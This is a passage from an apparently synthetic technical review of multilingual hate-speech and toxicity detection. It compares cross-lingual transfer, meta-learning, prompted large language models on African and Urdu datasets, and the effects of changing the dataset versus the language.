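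The averages are more reliable than the single-language scores because each language apart from English and Spanish has only 137 to 245 test sentences. Fewer than 3% of MuTox's Bengali test utterances were toxic, and at that rate a test set would have about six toxic sentences. An AUC based on so few could easily be wrong by 0.1.

The way the researchers collected the sentences may also favour transfer from English. For most of the 28 languages, they found many of the candidates by running an English toxicity classifier on the English side of matched sentence pairs, and found others using lists of toxic words. An insult that disappears in English and isn't on a list could enter the data only by chance, so the test probably contains too few of the local insults that cause coverage failures. Its clips of speech, two to eight seconds long, also lack the odd spellings and disguised words of online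 posts.

*Omnilingual MT* presents OmniTOX as a classifier for 1,600 languages but acknowledges that it has not been validated in more than 1,570 of them. All 30 tested languages are among the 200 that OmniSONAR learned first, with the most data. The test therefore shows how well OmniTOX works when a language has few toxicity labels, but not when the language also has little text. The text available for small languages is disproportionately formal or religious, so their embeddings may have the same weakness as adapters trained on Wikipedia.

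Freezing the encoder adds another risk, because if the encoder gives a vicious insult and a polite complaint almost the same vector, no amount of labelled data will let the small classifier separate them reliably. OmniSONAR had no training objective that specifically preserved differences in toxicity. Translations that soften an insult could even train the encoder to discard such differences.

The best embedding model can also vary between languages. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of classifier on six sets of embeddings in Lithuanian, Russian and English. Using about 12,000 labelled Lithuanian comments, their AUCs ranged from 0.826 with Google's EmbeddingGemma to 0.887 with Jina Embeddings. In English, Multilingual E5 came first and EmbeddingGemma second.

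The detectors were trained and tested within each language, so the results don't measure transfer from English. But they show that a developer who picks an embedding model by its English score may pick a poor one for the target language. Labelling only hateful comments to save work didn't succeed either, as a detector trained on those alone scored at most 0.689 in Lithuanian.

### Training a classifier to adapt

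Meta-learning uses labels in several languages to find a starting point from which a classifier can adapt quickly to another language. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Awal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in a method called HateMAML, which starts with an encoder fine-tuned on English hate-speech data and then repeatedly simulates a move to new data.

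Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters. Each simulation takes a small batch of labelled posts, *S*, and makes one ordinary training step:

θ′ = θ − α∇*L*<sub>*S*</sub>(θ)

*L* is the classification error, ∇*L* is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the step size. The method then measures the error of the adjusted parameters θ′ on posts outside the batch, some of them from a different language or dataset. It changes the original θ so that a similar step would produce a lower error next time. This trains the classifier to keep working after a change of language, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to fit its training posts.

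In the zero-shot test, HateMAML had labels in English and one other language but none in the target language. Awal and colleagues compared it with XLM-R fine-tuned on English. On the six test sets where they ran both, HateMAML averaged a macro F1 of 0.62 and XLM-R 0.54. Some of that gain may come from the second language's labels, which XLM-R didn't have. An earlier meta-learning method that also used a second language scored 0.60.

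A variant called self-training needs labelled data only in English. The English-trained classifier labels posts in the target language, and HateMAML trains on 300 of its confident predictions. The improved classifier then relabels the posts, and the process repeats for about five rounds. On the same six test sets, self-training averaged 0.63, slightly above the version with a second labelled language. Self-training scores lower in the published averages, but those cover different test sets.

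Self-training also uses unlabelled native posts, but it can reinforce mistakes. If the English-trained classifier confidently labels a local slur harmless, the next round trains on that error. In Spanish, self-training raised macro F1 only from 0.42 to 0.44.

Awal and colleagues also trained on labels in English, Spanish, Italian, Danish and German, then tested on Arabic, Greek, Turkish and Hindi. With 2,048 posts per training language, HateMAML averaged 0.59 on the four new languages, compared with 0.49 for ordinary fine-tuning of XLM-R. But the fine-tuned XLM-R's scores varied widely between runs, even in the languages it trained on. In German the standard deviation was 0.21, which suggests that some runs failed. With multilingual BERT, an older encoder that trained more reliably, HateMAML averaged 0.53 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.51.

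More labelled posts in the five training languages did not improve results on the four held-out languages. HateMAML's average on the held-out languages, again with XLM-R, fell from 0.59 to 0.56 when the number of posts per training language rose from 1,024 to 4,096. Adding 1,024 labelled posts in each held-out language to the smaller training set raised the average to 0.71.

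## How well do prompted large language models recognise toxicity in these languages?

Prompted large language models usually recognise hate and abuse less well than classifiers fine-tuned on a few thousand native posts. On the African tweets in AfriHate, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 62 out of 100 with no examples in the prompt and about 71 with 20, while the best fine-tuned encoder scored 78. But GPT-4o did better than the encoder in some languages where the training data contained very few hateful posts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and many of the other models tested are older or much smaller, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

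### From a prompt to a label

A language model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the developer has to turn those probabilities into a toxicity label. One way is to compare the probabilities of a few chosen words. If, given a post, the model assigns 0.30 to "hate", 0.45 to "abusive" and 0.05 to "neutral", the label is "abusive". *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) used this method on tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with candidate words such as "normal", "acceptable", "racist" and "hateful". The early models in that study performed poorly, and examples in the prompt barely helped.

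Developers usually classify text with a chat model by letting it write an answer, then searching that answer for a label. Kara-Isitt and colleagues asked for one word, HATE, OFFENSIVE or NORMAL, took the first of the three that appeared, and counted an answer with none of them as a refusal. The answer format can affect a model's score as much as its ability to recognise toxicity does. When Edman and colleagues fine-tuned language models on hate-speech tasks, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, often failed to follow the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". The researchers also got much better results when models chose a letter instead of writing out the name of a category.

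A prompted model returns a written label without a score. Unless the provider also reveals the probabilities, a moderator can't make the system stricter by moving a threshold and has to change the prompt instead.

Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights, but it still requires labelled examples. If speakers of the target language wrote and labelled them, a few-shot score measures how well the model performs with a small amount of native data.

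### Where prompting can fail

A model trained on little text in a language may not recognise its slurs. In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested five families of models on expert-labelled text in Afaan Oromo, Amharic and Tigrinya. The models did well in English but significantly worse in the three Ethiopian languages.

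Tokenisation, the splitting of text into fragments, may add to the problem, as it can for encoders. Splitting words into many short fragments also makes each post and example longer, which usually raises the price because providers tend to charge by the fragment. There is little direct evidence of how much tokenisation harms detection. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the best encoder result in Yorùbá to a tokeniser designed for African languages, but the encoders they compared also differed in other ways.

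A model may also apply a different definition of hate from the one the annotators used. The AfriHate prompts used definitions from the United Nations and the Merriam-Webster dictionary, while the annotators could also count attacks over politics as hate. The UN definition doesn't list politics among the grounds for hate speech, so a model that followed it closely might reject posts that the annotators called hateful. This could help explain why GPT-4o scored only 64 on hate in Tigrinya, where most targets are political, against 85 for the fine-tuned encoder. But almost nine-tenths of the recorded targets in Kinyarwanda are political too, and GPT-4o beat the encoder on hate in that language by 82 to 79.

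Results also depend on how the developer words the prompt. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, 2025) compared several kinds of prompt in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese. It used open models from the LLaMA, Aya, Qwen and BloomZ families. The best prompt often differed between languages, and adding examples helped in some languages but not in others. A developer therefore needs labelled posts in the target language to find the best prompt, even if that prompt contains no examples.

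Prompting did worse than fine-tuned encoders on most of the collections of real posts, but better on functional tests. Functional tests may favour prompting because they follow an explicit definition, which a prompt can include. An encoder trained on one collection of posts also learns that collection's topics and labelling habits, which help little with sentences written for a test. All eight languages have a fair amount of text, so these results may overstate performance in a language with less, such as Twi.

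Some models flag far too much text as hateful. On the AfriHate tests, Mistral-7B prompted without examples had macro F1 scores of 8.4 in Twi, 20.8 in Oromo and 6.8 in Nigerian Pidgin. A program that labelled every tweet hateful would score about 8.4, 20.9 and 6.7, so Mistral probably labelled nearly everything as hate. LLaMA-2 similarly seems to have given nearly every Ukrainian tweet the same label. Including five examples in the prompt raised Mistral's average score over the 15 AfriHate languages from 13 to 39.

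Refusals were rare in the Urdu tests. GPT-4o refused to translate 23 of about 4,560 posts, and the other four models refused six between them. But Kara-Isitt and colleagues left the refused posts out of the analysis, and those posts may have been among the most abusive.

### Fifteen African languages

Muhammad and colleagues collected tweets posted between 2012 and 2023, mainly by searching for keywords, accounts and locations. Native speakers suggested hateful, abusive or controversial words, and in some languages social media influencers asked their followers for more. But in several languages most tweets in a first sample were harmless, so annotators picked out the likely hateful and abusive ones before the full labelling. Hate is therefore much more common in the data than on Twitter. The collections range from 1,250 tweets in Algerian Arabic to about 21,000 in Swahili.

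The researchers fine-tuned four models pre-trained on African languages. The best was AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder whose pre-training covered all 15 languages. It did better when fine-tuned on all the languages together than on each separately. The researchers also prompted GPT-4o and nine open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, using five prompt wordings. They report average scores for GPT-4o of 61.9 without examples and 70.8 with 20 in their text, but 62.7 and 71.7 in their table.

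These averages, and the encoder's 78.2, are labelled macro F1, but they seem to give more weight to larger classes. For example, the encoder's scores for the three Yorùbá classes average 59.4, yet the main table lists 74.3. Weighting the classes by size gives about 75, and also reproduces several of GPT-4o's scores. Hate is the smallest class in nine of the 15 languages, so the headline averages partly hide poor results on it.

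A separate table gives a score for each class, based on one training run of the encoder and one wording of the GPT-4o prompt with 20 examples. Macro F1 in that table averages 74.3 for the encoder trained on all 15 languages and 68.0 for GPT-4o.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Encoder, macro F1 | GPT-4o, macro F1 | Encoder, hate F1 | GPT-4o, hate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 147 | 84.3 | 70.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
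| Yorùbá | 150 | 59.4 | 71.5 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Algerian Arabic | 162 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
| Xhosa | 210 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Igbo | 251 | 88.3 | 76.9 | 91.2 | 75.4 |
| Hausa | 343 | 78.1 | 59.4 | 72.8 | 40.8 |
| Somali | 388 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| Twi | 443 | 63.7 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 54.5 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 674 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 68.7 | 61.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
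| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 77.1 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 75.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 72.8 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 74.5 | 56.2 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 89.5 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 80.5 |

The paper's table of class sizes swaps the two Arabic dialects, and the counts above correct this.

GPT-4o had the higher macro F1 in Algerian Arabic, Somali and Yorùbá, and it was within about one point in Nigerian Pidgin and Twi. It trailed by 24 points in Xhosa and by 18 or 19 in Hausa and Tigrinya. Annotator agreement doesn't explain this pattern. Agreement was lowest in Somali and Tigrinya, but GPT-4o had the higher score in Somali and a much lower one in Tigrinya.

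The first five examples helped most. On the headline measure, they raised GPT-4o's average from 62.7 to 68.7, and another 15 added only three points. The average for Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, rose from 37.0 to 57.4 with five examples and reached only 58.9 with 20. Five tweets can't teach a model much slang, so they probably helped mostly by showing the answer format and how the annotators distinguished abusive from hateful tweets. More examples would then add little, whereas a fine-tuned encoder can keep learning new words from thousands of posts.

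Prompting makes better use of very small amounts of native data than training a small classifier does. Muhammad and colleagues also tried SetFit, which trains one from a few examples, with LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. With 20 examples, SetFit averaged 53.0, below Gemma's 58.9 and well below GPT-4o.

### Why prompting can win when examples are scarce

Algerian Arabic had only 716 training tweets. AfroXLMR-76L scored 57.1 when trained on those tweets alone and 69.0 when trained on all 15 languages, while GPT-4o scored 73.7. GPT-4o's 4.7-point lead over the multilingual training result could be due to chance, because the test has only 323 tweets. But on the headline measure, GPT-4o scored 73.8 even without examples, compared with 63.3 for the encoder trained on all the languages.

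The gap is much larger for hate in Yorùbá, where the encoder trained only on Yorùbá scored 6.9 and GPT-4o scored 53.0. A classifier would score 6.9 if, for example, it caught four of 100 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 12 others. The whole Yorùbá collection has 150 hateful tweets, and Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 examples of every class in each test set. That left at most 50 hateful tweets for training and development, alongside more than 3,000 other training tweets.

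If only 1.5% of the training posts are hateful, a classifier that never predicts hate is right on 98.5% of them, and the few hateful posts have little influence on its weights. Those posts also show only a few of the ways people express hate. A prompted model has a definition of hate in its prompt and can apply what it learned about insults and ethnic groups during pre-training, so it doesn't have to learn what "hate" means from 50 tweets.

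The data split also put the encoder at a disadvantage, because hate was very rare in the training data but makes up about 12% of the Yorùbá test set. A classifier tends to predict a class too seldom when it is that rare in training. Giving errors on hateful posts more weight during training or lowering the threshold for predicting hate might recover some of the loss, but the paper doesn't mention either method.

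Prompting doesn't always beat a trained encoder, even when labelled data is scarce. Zulu has only 147 hateful tweets, of which no more than 47 were available for training and development, yet the encoder trained only on Zulu scored 68.8 on hate, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.8. Training on the other languages as well raised the encoder's score to 79.6. In Xhosa, which has 210 hateful tweets, the encoder trained only on Xhosa scored 66.2 and GPT-4o scored 38.5.

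Hate in Zulu may be easier to learn because it is more uniform. About 95% of the recorded targets in Zulu are ethnic, compared with about 41% in Yorùbá, where attacks over politics, religion and other grounds are also common. A few dozen examples may be enough to cover most of the words people use against one kind of target, but too few to cover several kinds. These percentages are only a rough guide because the published target counts don't match the numbers of hateful tweets.

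### Urdu in two scripts

People write Urdu in the Nastaliq script and in Latin letters (Roman Urdu). Kara-Isitt and colleagues took about 4,400 posts from five collections, in both scripts and in a mixture of Roman Urdu and English. Each model labelled every post in its original form, translated it into English, and then labelled its own translation. The table shows how often the label changed, and how often it changed from normal to hateful or offensive.

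| Model | Label changed | Flagged only in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

The researchers describe the last column as harm missed in Urdu, but they didn't check which label was right. A flag that appears only in English may be a false alarm caused by the translation. Most label changes were also either switches between hateful and offensive or flags that appeared only in Urdu. With GPT-4o, for example, 18.0% of labels changed, but only 2.4% went from normal in Urdu to harmful in English.

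Some of the changes may have nothing to do with language, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The study doesn't report how often that happened, and its English control can't show it, because the researchers built the control in a way that rules out any changes. Even so, the gap between the two small open models and the three larger ones is too wide to be due to chance.

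All five models gave their most consistent labels on Roman Urdu and the mixed text. The researchers suggest that Roman Urdu shares more word fragments with English, which would fit the idea that tokenisation matters. But the posts in each script came from a different collection, and the mixed collection originally had labels for emotions, not hate. A fair test would use the same posts written in both scripts.

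A more important finding may be that all five models answered "normal" for 1,216 posts that human annotators had labelled as hate, more than a fifth of all the posts in the experiment. Different boundaries between hate and ordinary rudeness can't explain this, because the models could have answered "offensive". Either all five models miss much of the same hate or many of the labels are wrong. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found one post that defended a religious minority but was labelled as hate, and nobody has reviewed the rest.

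*Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu*, a master's thesis by Zubair (2025), compares models' accuracy on 72,771 comments with native labels, 18% of them toxic. GPT-3.5 had a macro F1 of 0.67 with no examples in the prompt and 0.86 with ten. Mistral-7B reached 0.94 after fine-tuning on 60% of the comments, about 43,700. Multilingual BERT, a much smaller encoder, reached 0.82 after similar training.

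The few-shot score is probably too high. GPT-3.5 labelled the comments in batches of 100, and Zubair took the ten examples, five toxic and five harmless, from the batch being labelled. An average batch has about 18 toxic comments, so the prompt contained the correct labels for more than a quarter of them. If GPT-3.5 copied those labels, its macro F1 on the other 90 comments would be about 0.82, which is still far above 0.67 but no better than fine-tuned multilingual BERT.

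The prompts also used about 7,280 labelled native comments in total, because Zubair drew ten new examples for each of the 728 batches. A developer with only ten labelled comments would have to reuse them in every prompt, and the result would depend on which ten they were.

Zubair also trained multilingual BERT to fill in a missing word after each comment, such as the Roman Urdu for "bad" or "good", using 128 labelled comments for training and another 128 for validation. It reached 0.69, so a few hundred native labels were enough for a small encoder to match GPT-3.5 prompted without examples.

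### Does training on English hate speech help?

A developer can also fine-tune a language model on the large supply of labelled English data before prompting it in another language. Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets and called the result HIPPO. On 17 English tasks, HIPPO averaged 70.3, compared with 50.4 for the original Qwen model and 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT5-mini, both prompted without examples.

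Much of that gain came from learning how each dataset's annotators applied their labels. When the researchers left a dataset out of training and tested on it, the average was 56.4, so only six of the 20 points carried over to an unfamiliar English dataset. A prompted model faces the same difficulty in any language, because a sentence or two of instructions can't convey everything the annotators agreed on. The prompts in this study also didn't define the labels, which probably lowered the prompted models' scores.

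The full English training made HIPPO worse in other languages. It scored lower than the original model on classification and on Multilingual HateCheck, where its results were worst in Arabic and Hindi. It was especially poor at recognising slurs, which differ between languages, but nearly perfect on harmless sentences. Edman and colleagues attribute the latter to the amount of harmless text in pre-training. HIPPO may also answer "no" when it doesn't recognise the words, which would explain both the missed slurs and the high score on harmless sentences.

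A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset roughly matched the original model on classification and generally beat it on HateCheck. Some English training can therefore teach the model the task without much damage to its performance in other languages. The researchers expect that training data in those languages, which the experiment didn't include, would help more.

### Newer models

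In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1's labels for tweets with those of trained native speakers. GPT-5.1 is newer than the models discussed above. The tweets were a representative sample from one day in September 2022, in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The prompt included no examples, but it defined hate speech, listed its common forms and instructed the model to label merely offensive posts as non-hate.

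Whenever GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hateful tweets, most of its flags were wrong, partly because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. At that rate, a model that catches 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 232 hateful tweets and 1,994 harmless ones in every 100,000, for a precision of about 10%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, the same model would have a precision of 98%. So GPT-5.1's low precision here doesn't mean it is worse than GPT-4o was on AfriHate, where hate is much more common.

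Tonneau and colleagues also found that detection was particularly poor in the non-European languages. Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish have far more text online than Oromo or Twi, so the test is weak evidence of how GPT-5.1 would do in languages like those two.

*GENDIS* (2026) includes a still newer model, GPT-5.4, and 9,600 human-labelled comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, but the labels record whether a comment is about gender and what attitude it expresses, so scores on them don't measure how well a model recognises toxicity. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides functional tests for Southeast Asian languages.

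None of the toxicity scores above comes from a current frontier model. Running one on AfriHate's 14,250 test tweets would allow a direct comparison with GPT-4o, but the labels have been public since 2025, so a newer model may have seen them in training. A fair test would also need some newly labelled tweets. Even then, the result might be hard to reproduce. Kara-Isitt and colleagues couldn't rerun part of their study on Llama and Qwen because the companies hosting the models had withdrawn access. A moderation service that relies on a hosted model could lose access in the same way.

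## Is the obstacle the language, the culture or the dataset?

All three can be obstacles, and how much each one matters varies between experiments. Suppose an English-trained classifier scores 0.80 on English posts and 0.50 on Arabic ones. The Arabic posts contain unfamiliar words, attack different groups and break different taboos, and different researchers collected and labelled them under different rules. To measure how much each difference contributes to the 30-point gap, researchers have to hold some of the others constant, for example by translating the same posts into several languages or by switching datasets within English. Switching datasets within English has lowered scores by as much as 36 points, and changing only the language has lowered them by anywhere from 0 to about 40 points.

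### The same posts in six languages

In *XHATE-999*, Glavaš, Karan and Vulić (2020) changed only the language. They took 999 English texts from three existing datasets: 600 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, 300 Facebook and Twitter posts labelled for aggression, and 99 comments on Fox News stories labelled for hate. Native speakers of Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish corrected Google's translations, taking about 45 hours per language. They were told to keep each text as abusive as the original, even if that meant inventing a new insult to replace a pun.

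The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R on English data from the same source as each test. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the two larger sets. The English scores are the best XLM-R achieved with any of the training sets, so they may slightly exaggerate the drop.

| Test | English | German | Croatian | Russian | Albanian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 89.2 | 74.6 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 48.8 |
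| Social-media aggression | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

When the language changed, scores on the Wikipedia comments fell by 15 points in German and 40 in Turkish. Scores on the social-media posts fell by at most five. That small drop may be weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because about half of the posts are abusive. If the scores are for the abusive class, a program that flagged every post would score about 67.

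Glavaš and colleagues also switched datasets within English, using the English encoder RoBERTa, and the pattern reversed. Training on Wikipedia comments instead of social-media posts lowered F1 on the social-media posts from 77.2 to 50.4, although the Wikipedia training set was seven times larger. The opposite switch lowered F1 on the Wikipedia comments only from 87.8 to 82.6. The dataset was therefore a bigger obstacle than the language for social-media posts, but a smaller one for Wikipedia comments.

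When a classifier was right about the English text but wrong about its translation, 90% of the errors were missed abuse. Many of these texts used an idiom such as "bird brain", a disguised spelling such as "id1ot", or a word whose usual meaning is harmless.

Training on unlabelled text recovered a good part of the loss. Glavaš and colleagues continued XLM-R's pre-training on between 27,000 and 200,000 web sentences in each target language before fine-tuning it on English labels. The average score on the Wikipedia comments in the five languages rose from 63.6 to 72.2, and Turkish gained 16 points. Choosing sentences that contained words from a list of abusive terms raised the average only a little further, to 73.9. The list was crude, though, and a better one might have helped more. Google had translated "gay" into the German for "cheerful" and "screw" into the German for the metal fastener.

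The experiment excludes culture by design. The researchers dropped texts that depended on local knowledge, and the remaining texts all cover topics that people were arguing about in English. The loss could be larger on real Turkish posts, which also include local slurs and targets that translated corpora lack.

### Swearing that looks like hate

Local taboos can greatly reduce a classifier's performance in a new language, even when both languages have plenty of text. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets, with separate datasets for hate against immigrants and hate against women. On Spanish tweets about immigrants, the English-trained classifier had a macro F1 of 0.63, the same as the Spanish-trained one. On Spanish tweets about women, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.84 for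 the Spanish-trained one. Both comparisons involve the same two languages, so the distance between English and Spanish can't explain why only the second shows a gap.

Much of the loss came from a few expressions. The Italian *porca puttana* literally combines "pig" and "whore", but people say it when a washing machine breaks, as English speakers say "damn it". *Puta* in Spanish can be a misogynistic insult or a cry of surprise. English speakers don't use the equivalent words this way, so a classifier trained on English or Spanish classified the Italian phrase as an attack on women. Of 294 Italian tweets containing such expressions, a classifier trained without Italian labels got nine right, compared with 291 for one trained on Italian.

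Those 294 tweets make up 29% of the Italian test set, partly because its tweets were collected by keyword search. If only 1% of the tweets contained such phrases, the same weakness would cause about ten errors in every 1,000 tweets instead of 285. The taboo is a real difference between the languages, but how much it lowers the score depends on how the dataset was assembled.

The problem also takes little data to fix. Adding 25 Italian tweets, 1% of the Italian training set, to the English and Spanish data raised macro F1 from 0.44 to 0.66. XLM-R had a milder form of the same problem. Trained on English, it scored 0.60 on the Italian tweets about women, while multilingual BERT scored 0.45.

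On the English data about immigrants, a classifier failed without any change of language. Trained on English, it scored only 0.37 on English tweets, while one trained on Italian scored 0.64 on the same tweets. Nozza traced the low score to hashtags such as #SendThemBack, which had guided the collection of the English data and which the English-trained classifier relied on too heavily. Removing them from its training data raised its score to 0.44.

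### Splitting the loss in two

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance drops when the dataset changes and when the language changes too. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on OLID, the English tweets that Dmonte and colleagues translated, and tested it without further training on MLMA, a hate-speech dataset with separate posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 was 0.795 on OLID, and on MLMA it was 0.431 for English, 0.366 for French and 0.254 for Arabic.

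The fall from OLID to the English part of MLMA involves no change of language, so they call it the dataset effect:

0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

The further fall from English to another language within MLMA is the language effect:

French: 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065
Arabic: 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

By this measure, changing the dataset lowers performance two to six times as much as changing the language. The two datasets differ greatly. OLID's annotators mostly looked for direct insults and profanity, while MLMA's posts came from searches for identity words and include much indirect prejudice. Ren and colleagues also counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", so a classifier had to flag even posts labelled only "disrespectful".

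The measured language effect is probably too small, however, because the classifier was already performing badly after the change of dataset. Between 73% and 88% of the MLMA test posts are offensive, and a program that flagged every post would have a macro F1 of 0.47 in English, 0.44 in French and 0.42 in Arabic. The classifier did worse than that in every language. In Arabic it scored 0.254, which left little room for a further drop, since a program that never flagged anything would score 0.21. In *XHATE-999*, where the language changed but the dataset didn't, the loss in some languages was far larger.

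The French and Arabic posts are not translations of the English ones either, so the "language" part includes any differences in topics, targets and annotators within MLMA.

Ren and colleagues conclude that class balance matters more than the distance between languages, because training on MLMA helped more in languages with a larger share of harmless posts. It helped most in Arabic, then French, then English. But before that training, the classifier had done worst in Arabic and best in English, so the languages that gained most also had the most room to improve. Three languages are too few to separate these explanations.

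### What adaptation does to English

The same study also measured how adapting a classifier to a new language affects its performance on the original task, which most work on transfer omits. Continuing to fine-tune the OLID classifier on 500 Arabic posts raised its Arabic score from 0.25 to 0.68, and 500 French posts raised its French score from 0.37 to 0.61. But macro F1 on OLID, the original task, fell by 14 points after training on Arabic and by 27 after training on French.

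The classifier's OLID score fell most after training on another 500 English posts, taken from MLMA. It dropped by 36 points on average, and the three runs ended at 0.69, 0.37 and 0.25. A new language can't have caused this drop. The MLMA posts are 88% offensive, and the classifier may have learned to flag nearly everything. OLID has about two harmless tweets for every offensive one, so flagging everything would score about 0.25, as the worst run did.

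Mixing the old data with the new largely avoided this loss. Three ways of training on OLID and MLMA together lowered the OLID score by only 3.2 to 4.1 points, and the best of them did about as well in Arabic and slightly better in French, but they used several thousand MLMA posts instead of 500. A developer who only needs an Arabic classifier can ignore the loss in English, but a platform that runs one classifier for all its languages should retest the existing languages each time it adds one.

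### Which language should supply the labels?

English is often a poor choice of training language. Bokaei and colleagues tested transfer across 182 language pairs drawn from 14 languages. They trained on up to about 9,000 posts per language, half of them hateful where the data allowed. Their main model was LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, and they repeated the work with two smaller Gemma models. The table gives macro F1 out of 100 for the newer Gemma model, Gemma 4, in the ten languages outside the western European group.

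| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Best other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 92 | 67 | German, 70 |
| Urdu | 88 | 56 | Bengali, 73 |
| Persian | 82 | 60 | Arabic or Indonesian, 75 |
| Arabic | 93 | 60 | Urdu, 71 |
| Hindi | 84 | 64 | Urdu, 84 |
| Bengali | 78 | 60 | Urdu, 80 |
| Indonesian | 84 | 55 | Arabic, 81 |
| Malay | 79 | 51 | Indonesian, 79 |
| Korean | 81 | 57 | Chinese, 75 |
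| Chinese | 86 | 59 | Korean, 71 |

The best other source averages 76, while English averages 59. The scores in the last column are inflated because it picks the best source by its test score, but English still trails by more than ten points in nine of the ten languages. Urdu training data matched Hindi data on the Hindi test even though the Urdu posts come from a Roman Urdu collection, so good transfer doesn't require a shared script.

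Bokaei and colleagues looked for causes by comparing the LLaMA-3 transfer scores for all 182 language pairs with three measurements. Linguistic similarity, calculated from a database of grammatical and family features, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the transfer score, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap between the years in which the two datasets were collected, and −0.19 for the difference in the number of hateful training posts. The published *p*-values overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, although each language appears in 26 of them.

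Similar languages tend to have similar datasets in this collection. The English, French, Spanish and German data cover the same years, and the English and French datasets share a labelling scheme and a definition of hate. Some of the apparent effect of linguistic similarity could therefore come from similarities between the datasets.

The study has only one dataset per language, so every classifier trained in the test language was also trained on posts from the same dataset as the test posts. The study can't show how much of the French-trained classifier's 16-point lead over the English-trained one on French posts is due to the language rather than the dataset. A second dataset in each language would help separate the two. In Ren and colleagues' test, switching datasets within English lowered scores by more than twice that 16-point gap.

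### When adding languages helps

The researchers identified five groups of languages that transferred well within each group: Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and French, Spanish, English and German. Training on a whole group usually beat training on one language. Scores rose by six points for Spanish and five each for Urdu, Hindi and German, but did not rise for Korean.

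The text of the paper gives the average gain as 5.62 points, but the gains in its table total 40 over 14 languages, an average of 2.9. Leaving out Turkish, which belongs to no group and gained nothing, raises this only to 3.1. An average of 5.62 would require nearly every language to gain as much as Spanish did. The averages given for the two Gemma models, 2.4 and 2.1, match their tables, so 5.62 is probably a calculation error or a leftover from an earlier draft.

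Pooling the full data from all 14 languages helped seven of them by two to five points and hurt the other seven. Persian and Malay each lost 16 points, Bengali 13 and Hindi 12. The seven languages that got worse lost 9.7 points on average, though the text gives 5.43 for the lower-resource languages.

Differences in dataset size can't fully explain the losses. A second experiment used only 2,000 posts from each language, and scores still fell by 13 points for Persian, 15 for Malay and 10 for Bengali. Persian had only 2,060 training posts, so the balanced mixture contained nearly all of them. Adding posts from other languages must have lowered the Persian score, perhaps because their annotators had applied different standards.

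Another test removed each language's own posts from its group before training. The results look too good to rely on. A classifier trained without any Arabic posts scored 93 in Arabic, higher than the 91 of a classifier trained on Arabic. Training on Persian alone had given only 63. All four languages in Arabic's group scored the same with and without their own data. The baselines for Hindi and Bengali are also five and nine points lower in this test than in the main results.

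### Is shared culture the explanation?

Some language pairs that transfer well are not closely related. For example, LLaMA-3 trained on Indonesian scored 79 in Persian, and training on Arabic gave a score of 70 in Urdu. Bokaei and colleagues suggest that shared culture may explain such cases, but they present this as a hypothesis because they didn't measure cultural similarity. When they read the posts by hand, they found that Arabic data helped with religious and political hate in Persian, and that Indonesian and Malay writers use similar metaphors and call people "dog" or "devil". Their 2025 study of Persian also found that Arabic and Indonesian were better sources than English.

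Similar labelling habits could produce the same pattern. One Malay tweet labelled as hate complains that car drivers squeeze motorcyclists off the road. The Indonesian-trained classifier flagged it and the Malay-trained one didn't. The tweet attacks no protected group, so the Indonesian-trained classifier may have matched the label because annotators labelled angry complaints as hate in both datasets.

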